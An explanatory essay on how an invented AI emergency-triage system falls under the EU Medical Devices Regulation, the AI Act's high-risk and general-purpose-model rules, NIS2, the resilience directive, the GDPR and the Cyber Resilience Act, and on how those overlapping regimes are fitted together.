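# When One AI System Falls Under Several Safety Regimes at Once

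## Why can one AI system fall under several safety regimes?

A safety regime is a set of binding rules meant to prevent one kind of harm. Each has its own test for what it covers, its own duties and its own enforcing authority. Many ordinary products fall under more than one. A toy car with a radio transmitter, for example, must satisfy the European Union's rules on both toys and radio equipment, because the car could choke a child and the transmitter could interfere with other people's signals.

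An AI system can also fall under several regimes, but less directly than the toy car, which is one object with two hazards. The system often contains a model that a company trained before anyone had decided what this particular system would do, and the customer may be under special rules because the public depends on it. Law can therefore reach the system through the product, the model inside it, or the organisation that uses it. A trigger is a fact that brings a system, its maker or its user under a regime.

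The triage system, an invented example, has all of these features. A company uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The company then builds software on the model and sells it under its own name. The software ranks emergency calls and patients by urgency and suggests next steps to clinicians, and its instructions for use describe these functions. A regional hospital group buys and uses the software. Critical infrastructure law also covers the group. That law applies to organisations whose services a society can't easily do without.

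### Purpose, capability and user

Whether medical device law covers a product depends on what the product is for. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers any instrument, software or other article that the manufacturer intends for one of several medical purposes, including the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction and treatment of disease. A product's intended purpose is the use that its manufacturer declares in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation.

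This has some consequences that a newcomer might not expect. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which representatives of the member states endorsed, puts invoicing and staff-planning software outside the regime, however much a hospital relies on it. Software that interprets electrocardiograms for a doctor can come inside, and it makes no difference whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The group also states that the risk of harm to patients "is not a criterion" for whether software counts as a device. Risk matters afterwards, when the classification rules sort devices into risk classes. (The guidance binds nobody; only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding reading.)

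A clinician who types a patient's symptoms into an ordinary chatbot does not turn the chatbot into a medical device. *Digital Health*, by the law firm CMS, reproduces a recital of the Medical Devices Regulation that distinguishes software with a specific medical purpose from software for general purposes, "even when used in a healthcare setting". The chatbot's status would change if its maker began to advertise it for sorting emergency patients, even if its code stayed the same.

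The rules on general-purpose models instead start from what the model can do, whichever products it ends up in. They are part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Every company that offers such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Companies whose models carry "systemic risk" have further duties, including notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. Systemic risk means, roughly, a danger that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products that depend on them.

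Because capability is hard to measure, the legislators added a numerical threshold. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations on numbers). The Commission can also place a model in the category by its own decision, based on the model's capabilities or impact, and can amend the threshold as the technology changes.

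*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that the number of calculations used to train a model was the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and regulators can quantify it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is more critical of such thresholds. Its main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in a vetoed Californian bill. The paper also points out that it is unclear whether the count should include computation used to produce artificial training data or to repeat part of a training run that crashed. These are good objections to relying on a threshold alone, but they have less force against the EU version,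 where the number creates a presumption and the Commission can also cover a model below the threshold. Even so, a model's status can depend on accounting choices that have no bearing on how it behaves in a hospital.

Critical infrastructure law covers organisations, such as hospital groups and grid operators, because of the services they provide, whatever software they run. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from Directive (EU) 2022/2557. Its list of "serious incidents" includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, along with death and serious harm to health.

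Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour attaching rules to organisations, as American law has long done in banking and insurance, but they would attach them to the AI developer. They suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research. Critical infrastructure rules apply to the organisation delivering the service, which in the triage example is the customer.

### Why one trigger does not settle another

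Each of these triggers is a fact about a different thing, established at a different time. The developer settles the amount of computation by the end of the training run. The software maker settles the software's purpose when writing the instructions and sales material. The hospital group was already important to its region before either happened. None of these facts implies or rules out another, so all eight combinations of the three are possible.

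| Case | Medical purpose | Model above 10^25 operations | User under critical infrastructure law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same model steering part of an electricity grid | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heart-trace software with a small specialised model, bought by a football club | Yes | No | No |
| A writing assistant on a very large model, used by an advertising agency | No | Yes | No |
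| Conventional invoicing software in the hospital group | No | No | Yes |

The electricity case involves the same company and model as the main example, and only the declared purpose and the customer differ. Medical device law no longer applies, but the duties on the model stay the same because the model has not changed.

The variant also shows that "purpose" works differently across regimes. The AI Act applies its full set of safety requirements to systems it classes as high-risk, and one way into that class is to be a "safety component". Legislators rewrote the definition of that term in July 2026. In the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a component qualifies if its maker intends it to keep people or property safe, or if its failure would endanger them. Grid software that only cuts costs therefore doesn't qualify by purpose, but it could still qualify if its failure would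 endanger people or property. Under medical device law, by contrast, the risk of harm does not count towards whether software is a device.

The triggers are legally independent, but in practice they tend to occur together. For example, hospitals buy a lot of software with a medical purpose. Legislators can also make one regime's trigger part of another's. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, the AI Act applies "in conjunction with" a list of product laws for certain high-risk systems. The triage system's overlap between device law and the AI Act's high-risk rules is therefore partly deliberate. The system also falls under the rules for large models and for infrastructure because of what the company trained and whom it sold to, and nobody designed that further overlap with this product in mind.

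### Model, system and organisation

One AI system can fall under several safety regimes because their triggers apply to different things, such as a model or the system that contains it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes definitions for present-day neural networks in which a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). A system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. *Recital 97*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, describes models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own", and gives a user interface as an example of what they lack.

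In the triage example, the model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, plus the code to run it. The system adds the screen on which a nurse reads the ranking, the standing instructions to act as a triage assistant, the connection to patient records, and any filters the company has put on the output. The company could use the same model to build a legal research tool or a homework helper. The practical reason for regulating the model separately is that a flaw in its parameters could appear in every product that contains them, and a regulator who examined only finished products would keep finding the flaw without reaching its source.

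When a company builds an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) on another company's general-purpose model, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies "two distinct regulatory objects", often with two different companies responsible. In the triage system, one company is responsible for both the model and the system, but the duties do not merge. Under the same recital, a company that puts its own model into its own system and sells the result has the obligations for models in addition to those for systems. The exception for models used purely internally does not cover a company selling software to hospitals.

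The line between an AI model and an AI system is not always clear. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. Most of the official definitions derive from the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's own concept of a model broadened between 2019 and 2024, from a representation of the system's environment to more or less any function from inputs to outputs.

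Courts and regulators have already dealt with cases involving both a model and the application or service built on it. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the application because its added components had drawn that behaviour out of the underlying model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model, then allowed the service back after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the data may well have remained embedded in the model. A bad ranking from the triage system could likewise come from the model's parameters or from surrounding software that cut off the end of a long call transcript, and the nurse would see the same wrong number in either case.

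The hospital group is a third kind of regulated object because it is not placed on the market. If it replaced the triage system with paper forms, its status under critical infrastructure law would not change.

### Who carries the duties, and who checks

The AI Act assigns duties by role. *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the triage example, the company is the provider of both the model and the system. The hospital group is the deployer, and it also has separate obligations because it runs infrastructure.

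The checks also depend on each party's role. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The maker may do this alone for some products, but for others the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that the authorities have approved to test and certify products. Medical device law also relies on notified bodies. For one piece of software, then, the company may have to satisfy a notified body about the product and the Commission about the model, while the hospital group answers to another authority about its services.

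Some people expect overlapping regimes to act as layers of protection, each with a chance to catch what the others miss. A specialist in medical devices examines the clinical evidence, a specialist in large models looks for dangers that no single hospital could detect, and the hospital group's continuity staff prepare for the software to fail. Others expect the company to write the same risk assessment several times in different vocabularies and receive incompatible instructions from two authorities. They also expect a serious flaw to slip through because everyone assumes that somebody else has checked for it.

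The European Union's legislators addressed both possibilities in the preamble to their July 2026 amendments. They call on authorities to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement", and in the next paragraph they insist that cutting duplicate requirements must preserve the level of protection. Those aims are compatible only where a second requirement adds nothing to the first. The two expectations differ on whether that is true of the rules that apply to the triage system, or whether each rule prevents some harm that the others would allow.

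## Which EU regimes does the triage system fall under?

The triage system meets nearly all of the tests that determine whether EU regimes apply to software of its kind. It fails one that a hospital manager would probably expect it to meet, and an exclusion removes it from another regime. This section starts with medical device law because several of the other results depend on it.

### Medical device law

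Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*, describes device law as resting exclusively on the purpose that the manufacturer declares, so the company's instructions for use determine whether the triage system is a medical device. The medical purposes in the Medical Devices Regulation include "prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". Ranking patients by urgency means predicting who will get worse soonest without care, and the suggested next steps bear on treatment, so the triage system is a medical device.

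The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11 of Annex VIII covers software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions starts in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

Read literally, Rule 11 points to class III, because a patient may die in the waiting room if the software ranks a heart attack as indigestion. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, however, the class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software steers care. Triage counts as guiding clinical decisions, a step below making the diagnosis, which gives class IIb for patients in a critical condition. The choice between the two classes would matter to the company because class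 III has the heaviest requirements for clinical evidence. It makes no difference under the AI Act, because every class from IIa upwards requires a notified body.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

The AI Act applies to "AI systems", which it defines broadly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act with the July changes, gives the current definition as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The triage system clearly meets this definition.

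Article 6 then provides two routes into the high-risk class. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. The Medical Devices Regulation is one of the Annex I laws. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is the product itself when its maker sells it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and the product law regulates it directly. The triage system fits that description, and Rule 11 supplies the third-party assessment, so it is high-risk. (The Commission published the draft in May 2026 for comment. It is not binding, but it is good evidence of how authorities will read Article 6.)

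*EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives examples of how medical AI is classified. An algorithm that analyses scans to flag disease is itself a device, while AI that regulates the dose in an infusion pump is a safety component. Simple class I devices, which their makers certify themselves, are not high-risk.

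If the company could show that its software belonged in device class I, it would therefore no longer need a notified body, and the software would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1). The AI Act's requirements would still apply, because the software would remain high-risk by the other route.

Annex III lists uses that are high-risk in themselves. As first published (European Union, 2024), point 5(d) covers systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls", systems that dispatch emergency services or set their order of priority, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The triage system ranks both calls and patients, so it fits two of these descriptions. The last item is poorly drafted, because read literally it covers AI that dispatches triage systems, not AI that triages patients. The Commission repeats the literal wording but gives sensible examples, such as software that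 prioritises patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically. A company that rewrote its instructions to describe only a queueing tool for emergency patients might therefore fall outside device law but would still fall under Annex III.

The European Commission considers software high-risk if it listens to a call and helps the call-taker classify its severity, but not if it only transcribes a bad line and picks out keywords, since that doesn't evaluate the call. A company can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting its product into harmless pieces, because the Commission treats several AI systems as one where their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Only genuinely separable parts are excluded. According to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, one module with a listed use makes the entire system high-risk. A transcriber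 that feeds the triage ranking would count as part of that system.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. The triage system would remain high-risk even if it qualified, because the exemption applies only to the Annex III route and the system is already high-risk as a device. It also can't qualify, because the exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, and profiling, which the AI Act defines by reference to EU data protection law, includes automated evaluation of a person's health. Leaving the final decision to a nurse doesn't change this. The Commission's position is that human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls within Annex III, and that a provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring human involvement.

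If a triage system matches both routes, it is unclear when the duties start. The European Union's July amendments set 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems under Article 6(1). The Commission's draft puts triage systems that are devices needing third-party assessment under Article 6(1) and keeps Annex III for the rest, which suggests the later date for those devices. But Article 6(2) makes Annex III systems high-risk "in addition to" those in Article 6(1), with no exception for devices. The amended Act also has a rule on which assessment procedure to follow when a system falls under both, so the legislators evidently thought this could happen.

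The eight-month gap matters because of the Act's grace period. If a type of system is already on the market when the rules start, it can stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by August 2030.) If the company launched the triage system in spring 2028, it would have to comply from the first sale under the earlier date but possibly not for years under the later one, so a careful company would plan for December 2027.

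### The model underneath

The rules on general-purpose models do not depend on whether a model is used in medicine. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rule of thumb that is easier to check. A model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The company's model was trained with more than a hundred times that many operations.

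The model's training compute also exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations in Article 51, so the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.

In the example, the company is the provider of both the model and the system. A more common arrangement would be for a medical software firm to license somebody else's model and train it further on emergency records. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if the further training used more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

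If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the firm would have to use more than 10^25 operations, the systemic-risk threshold itself, to take on the model duties. Hardly any hospital supplier would do that. So it is unusual for one company to have both device duties and model duties, as with the triage system, and in most real cases the model duties would stay with the original developer. The model duties have applied since August 2025, roughly three years before the high-risk requirements for devices.

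### The hospital group and its supplier

NIS2, or Directive (EU) 2022/2555, is the EU's general cybersecurity law for organisations that others depend on. It applies based on sector and size. Healthcare providers fall under health, one of the listed sectors, and the size floor is about 50 staff, or a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. A regional hospital group is well above this floor, and with 250 or more staff it is an "essential" entity, subject to stricter supervision. The directive applies even if no authority has notified the group.

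NIS2 also lists medical device manufacturers, as a less critical sector. The company became a device manufacturer when it declared a medical purpose, and a company that can afford to train a model of this size isn't small. It is therefore likely to have NIS2 duties of its own, regardless of how important its customer is. These duties are easy to overlook because most people would think of the hospital as the infrastructure and the company as its supplier.

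The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2557, covers disruption more broadly, including floods, sabotage and pandemics. It applies only to organisations that their member state identifies. The state considers whether the organisation provides an essential service and whether an incident would significantly disrupt that service. Member states had until July 2026 to draw up their lists. In the example, the state has listed the hospital group. A neighbouring group of the same size might not be listed and so have only NIS2 duties. Every organisation identified under the resilience directive also falls under NIS2, whatever its size.

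The triage software is relevant under both directives because the group must manage the risks in the systems it relies on, which under NIS2 includes the security of its suppliers. Neither directive contains a test for the software itself.

### Two meanings of "critical infrastructure" in one Act

A hospital can count as critical infrastructure in one part of the AI Act and not in another. For serious incidents, the Act uses the resilience directive's definition, which covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system necessary for providing an essential service. Emergency care at an identified hospital fits that definition. The triage system arguably does too, if the emergency department can no longer run without it.

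Annex III point 2 makes AI systems high-risk when they serve as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list health, so the triage system falls outside point 2, however much the region depends on its hospitals. This makes little practical difference because the system is high-risk anyway.

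The grid variant from the earlier comparison, in which the same model steers part of an electricity network, gets the opposite result. If its declared purpose is to disconnect overloaded lines before they fail and start fires, it has a protective function in the supply of electricity. The European Commission adds the condition that a member state must have identified the operator under the resilience directive, which isn't obvious from the wording of point 2. If the operator has been identified, the grid variant is high-risk, with no device law involved.

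That extra condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says a provider must assess a system's intended use before putting it on the market. Yet a provider may not know which of its customers are on a national list, and the Commission accepts that customers need not disclose this. The Commission says providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or customers can require this in their contracts. That will probably work for large grid operators with good procurement lawyers, but it is still odd for a product's legal status to depend on a fact the buyer may keep confidential.

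The two uses of the term also concern different harms. The resilience directive aims to keep services running. For point 2, the Commission looks for a direct role in protecting the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and with it people and property. It excludes software that optimises traffic flow, for example, because a failure might affect the availability of the service but the software doesn't directly protect anybody. A hospital manager who hears that a system is "critical" would benefit from asking which sense is meant.

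### The new "safety component", tried on a scheduling tool

The triage system is itself a product, so there is no need to decide whether it is a safety component of something else. That question is crucial for much other hospital software, and the July 2026 amendments changed the answer for some of it.

As in the grid example, a component is a safety component under Article 3(14) if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The amendment added that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The Commission had already read the old text that way in its May draft, so the amendment mostly turns an existing interpretation into law.

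Three new paragraphs in Article 6 do the rest:

- Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, service efficiency, performance optimisation or quality control.
- Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, notwithstanding paragraph 1a.
- Paragraph 1c concerns the product around the component. If that product needs a third-party assessment solely because of other risks, such as radio interference, the assessment doesn't count.

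A tool that books outpatient appointments and allocates beds is meant to improve efficiency, so it has no safety function. If it fails, patients wait or two people turn up for the same slot. Paragraph 1a excludes it. The Commission also places appointment scheduling outside point 5(d), partly because scheduling doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies. Under paragraph 1c, the result would be the same if the tool ran on a wireless wall display that needs outside testing only for its use of the radio spectrum.

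Now suppose the tool schedules chemotherapy infusions, and a fault could leave a patient without treatment for a month. Its declared purpose is still efficiency, but the consequences of failure also count under paragraph 1b. One of the Commission's examples of this is a household gas appliance with AI that optimises combustion. Saving gas is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component because a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. The Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger, and a missed month of chemotherapy seems to meet that requirement.

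Even so, the infusion scheduler is probably not high-risk. A safety component is high-risk only if it also belongs to a product under an Annex I law that needs third-party assessment, or to one of the kinds of infrastructure in Annex III point 2. A standalone hospital scheduler belongs to neither, unless its maker gives it a medical purpose of its own. If the same scheduling function is built into an infusion pump and controls when the drug flows, it becomes a safety component of a device and is high-risk under Article 6(1), although the potential harm to the patient may be similar in both cases. Systems that avoid high-risk classification in this way are a problem for the whole regime, not only in hospitals.

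Article 3(14) covers danger to persons or property, whereas paragraph 1b mentions only "health and safety". An efficiency tool whose failure could wreck equipment without hurting anybody might therefore meet the definition, be excluded by paragraph 1a, and not be brought back in by paragraph 1b. One can reply that paragraph 1a doesn't exclude such a tool because it isn't used solely for "non-safety related" matters, but the text doesn't settle the point.

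### Personal data and the Cyber Resilience Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the easiest test to meet. It applies to the processing of personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, and the triage system processes names, symptoms and medical histories. Article 9 makes health data a special category, which organisations may process only under a listed exception, such as the one for providing health care. The hospital group is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. The company is a processor if it runs the software on the group's behalf. It is also a controller for any personal data in its own training set.

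Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The triage system could therefore fall under Article 22 if nurses almost always follow its ranking, even though they formally make the decisions.

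The company has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, for the triage system. The Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which broadly means hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The triage system connects to patient records, so it would meet this definition, but Article 2 excludes products to which the Medical Devices Regulation applies, because device law has its own requirements on information security.

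The Cyber Resilience Act's exclusion for medical devices applies to the product, not to the hospital or the company. The triage system is excluded, but a scheduling program with no medical purpose can fall under the Act even if it runs on the same hospital computers. The grid variant isn't a medical device either, so the company would have to meet the Act's requirements if it sold that version.

The table gives the results for the triage system, with the hospital group on its member state's list of critical entities.

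| Regime | Trigger | Result | Who bears the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulation | Declared medical purpose; Rule 11 sets the class | Applies; class IIb or III, notified body required | Company, as manufacturer |
| AI Act, Article 6(1) | AI system that is itself a device needing third-party assessment | High-risk; duties from August 2028 | Company as provider, hospital group as deployer |
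| AI Act, Annex III point 5(d) | Classifying emergency calls or triaging emergency patients | Matches; a start in December 2027 is arguable | Company as provider, hospital group as deployer |
| AI Act, Annex III point 2 | Safety component in listed infrastructure | Not met, as health is not listed; the grid variant meets it | Nobody for the triage system |
| AI Act, Article 51 | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Presumption of systemic risk | Company, as model provider |
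| NIS2 | Listed sector and sufficient size | Applies to the hospital group, and probably to the company as a device manufacturer | Each for its own systems |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Identification by the member state | Applies | Hospital group |
| GDPR | Processing of personal data | Applies, with stricter rules for health data | Hospital group as controller; company as processor, and as controller for its training data |
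| Cyber Resilience Act | Product with digital elements that can connect to a device or network | Excluded, because the system is a medical device | Nobody for the triage system |

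## When several EU laws apply, how are they fitted together?

When several EU product laws cover one product, the maker must by default comply with all of them in full before selling it. Lawyers call this cumulative application. The European Commission's handbook on product rules, the *Blue Guide*, treats it as the general rule.

A device manufacturer might hope for a way out through the old maxim that a specific law displaces a general one, since device law is specific to medicine. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and its counterpart for the AI Act, the Artificial Intelligence Board, rejected that reading. They endorsed 36 questions and answers on the two laws, known as MDCG 2025-6 or AIB 2025-1. MDCG (2025) describes "a simultaneous and complementary application" of device law and the AI Act, because device law deals with the risks of software but does not explicitly address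 the risks specific to AI. Each law is the more specific one on its own subject, so the maxim doesn't pick a winner. (This guidance isn't binding either.)

The default also holds outside product law. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, apart from a few provisions such as the new Article 4a. That article lets the company use health data or data on ethnic origin to check whether the triage system ranks some groups of patients too low, provided that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough and that the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias. Since July 2026 the hospital group may do the same. The duties on the general-purpose model also apply in addition to all the others.

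Under a literal reading of cumulative application, the company would have to write two technical files, run two quality systems and pass two assessments for the same software. EU legislators have several techniques for avoiding this. Some only merge the paperwork, while others remove duties altogether.

### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A now contains eleven laws that cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. For these products, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law.

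Section B contains nine laws on subjects such as cars, trains, ships' equipment and civil aviation. Under Article 2(2), only a few parts of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk systems in these products: the rule that classifies them as high-risk, a new provision on real-world testing, and the closing articles, several of which amend the sector laws. Manufacturers have to meet AI requirements only once the Commission has written them into the sector's rules.

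The European Union's July 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices where they were, a choice that remains disputed. Suppose the hospital group's pharmacy has a robot arm that fetches medicine, and a machine-learning component stops the arm when somebody comes near. Machinery law requires an outside assessment for certain safety components of this kind, so the component is high-risk. All of its AI requirements will be in machinery law, whereas the maker of the triage system has to consult both device law and the AI Act.

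For machinery, the Commission must write those requirements as delegated acts (supplementary rules that the legislators empower it to adopt and can veto). They have to apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and incident reporting, with a "consistent" level of protection. The wording for civil aviation is looser. When the Commission makes new aviation rules, the AI Act's requirements only have to "be taken into account", so it can consider a requirement and then decide against it.

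Section B also removes the AI Act's duties for the organisation using the system. The hospital group will have to assign trained people to oversee the triage system and keep its logs. It will have no such duties under the AI Act for the pharmacy robot, and the new machinery rules won't replace them, because they cover only how manufacturers design machines. General workplace safety law still applies, but it isn't specific to AI.

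### One assessment instead of two

A high-risk AI system that is also a Section A product goes through one conformity assessment, the one in the product law. Article 43(3) adds the AI Act's requirements to what the assessor checks. For the triage system, the company applies to a notified body under device law. That body examines the clinical evidence and, in the same procedure, checks whether the training data represented the patients, whether nurses can override the ranking, and whether the system keeps usable logs.

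The company has one procedure to schedule and pay for, but the notified body gains powers to check the AI requirements. Article 43(3) applies parts of Annex VII, which sets out how notified bodies examine AI systems. The notified body can get full access to the training, validation and test data where its work requires it, and it can run its own tests. If all other means fail to settle the matter, it can demand access to the trained model, including the relevant parameters. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the company must retrain the system before it applies again.

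These powers suit a company that trained a small model on thousands of scans, but the triage system is built on a much larger one. Annex VII doesn't settle whether the notified body could ask about all the model's training data or only about the emergency records the company used to adapt it. It also doesn't settle how much of the model the company would have to retrain.

The July 2026 amendments also let notified bodies for medical devices check the AI requirements under their existing authorisation, provided that the authorities have already assessed them against certain requirements of the AI Act, including technical competence. These bodies must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In its application, a notified body must use a new list of codes to specify which kinds of AI it can assess. For the triage system, it would need the code for medical devices and the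 one for generative AI, which includes systems built on general-purpose models. A body with long experience of AI that reads X-rays might have the medical device code and a code for another type of AI technology, but not the generative AI code.

The device class determines how thorough the check is. For most class IIb devices, the notified body examines the full technical file only for a representative device from each group of similar products. MDCG confirms in its thirteenth answer that these sampling rules also apply to the AI part of the assessment. If the company sold several similar class IIb products, the notified body could therefore issue the certificate without examining the triage system's own file. For class III devices, it would examine the file for each one.

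If the triage system were high-risk only under Annex III, the AI Act would let the company assess it without a notified body. But a new paragraph in Article 43(3) requires the provider of a system that is both a Section A product and an Annex III use to follow the product law's procedure, so being listed in Annex III doesn't exempt the triage system from outside assessment. MDCG had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, using an emergency triage system as its example.

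MDCG's wording went further, though. It said that where both annexes apply, Annex I "alone should prevail". Read broadly, that would take the triage system out of Annex III for every purpose, including the earlier start date of December 2027. The narrower reading, that Annex I prevails only for the assessment procedure, is more convincing, because MDCG was answering a question about assessment procedures and the legislators mentioned only the procedure when they wrote the rule into the Act.

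### One set of files

Three provisions of the AI Act let a manufacturer build the Act's requirements into its existing procedures. Article 8(2) covers testing, reporting and documentation, Article 9(10) covers risk management, and Article 17(3) covers quality management. Quality management here means the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. All three provisions are optional. MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to use Article 8(2), but adds that their devices must still comply fully with both laws.

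According to MDCG's sixth answer, the AI Act requires a quality management system to cover at least thirteen aspects. A device manufacturer will already have procedures for several, such as risk management and performance testing. It would have to add others, such as data governance, but can put them in the same manual. The twelfth answer deals with technical documentation, for which the Act requires a single file covering both laws.

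The seventh answer, on risk management, is the most instructive because it shows how much work remains after the files are merged. Suppose the company's risk file has an entry for a heart attack that the software ranks as indigestion. Device law requires the company to estimate how likely and how serious this is, reduce the risk as far as possible and weigh what remains against the benefits. For the same entry, the AI Act requires the company to ask whether the error is more common in women because the training data contained fewer of them, and whether nurses will stop questioning the ranking after a few months of good results. Merging the files saves the company little more than a second description of the heart attack, because it must still collect the data and run the tests that answer those questions.

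After the sale, both laws require the company to have a plan for monitoring the system in use, and it can also write one plan for both if this protects patients equally well. According to MDCG, the main change from device law is that the company must, where relevant, watch for interactions with other AI systems, for example if the hospital's bed-allocation software starts to use the triage ranking. If a system keeps learning, the expected changes don't trigger a new assessment under either law, provided the company describes them in advance and the notified body accepts them in the first assessment.

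The GDPR requires the hospital group to assess the effects on data protection before it processes health data on a large scale. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of Annex III system. Since July 2026, the group may copy or cite relevant parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. Article 27 does not apply to systems that are high-risk only as products, so on the broad reading of MDCG's answer the group could skip the fundamental rights assessment, which is another reason to be wary of that reading.

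MDCG called its answers a first set, and the July 2026 amendments have already made some of them out of date. For example, answer 31 still gives August 2027 as the start date for devices, and it applies the grace period to each unit sold, whereas the amended Act applies it to a whole type of system. The Commission must publish its own guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) by 1 August 2027.

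### Deemed compliance

Under a deemed-compliance rule, meeting one law's requirement counts as meeting another's. The July 2026 amendments added such a rule to Article 42(3) of the AI Act, repeating one that was already in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that the AI Act requires.

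The grid variant could use this rule. The company would do its security work once, under the Cyber Resilience Act. It would still have to prove that the system is accurate and robust, because those requirements stand beside cybersecurity in Article 15 of the AI Act and the rule doesn't cover them. (The AI Act's duties for the grid variant start on 2 December 2027, nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, so the shortcut may arrive slightly late.)

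Article 42(3) does not help the triage system because it covers only systems within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act, which excludes medical devices. Even if the company voluntarily met every requirement in that Act, the law would not deem the triage system compliant with anything. The company has to show that the software is secure under both device law and Article 15. The same notified body will assess both, and much of the evidence will be the same, so the practical loss is probably modest. Still, it is odd that exempting a device from one security law makes it harder to prove that the device satisfies another.

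### Displacement by an equivalent law

Under deemed compliance, the manufacturer still has the duty but meets it in another way. Article 4 of NIS2 goes further and removes the duty. If a sector-specific EU law requires organisations to manage cybersecurity risks or report significant incidents, and its requirements are at least equivalent in effect to those in NIS2, the corresponding parts of NIS2 do not apply to those organisations, and neither do NIS2's rules on supervision and enforcement.

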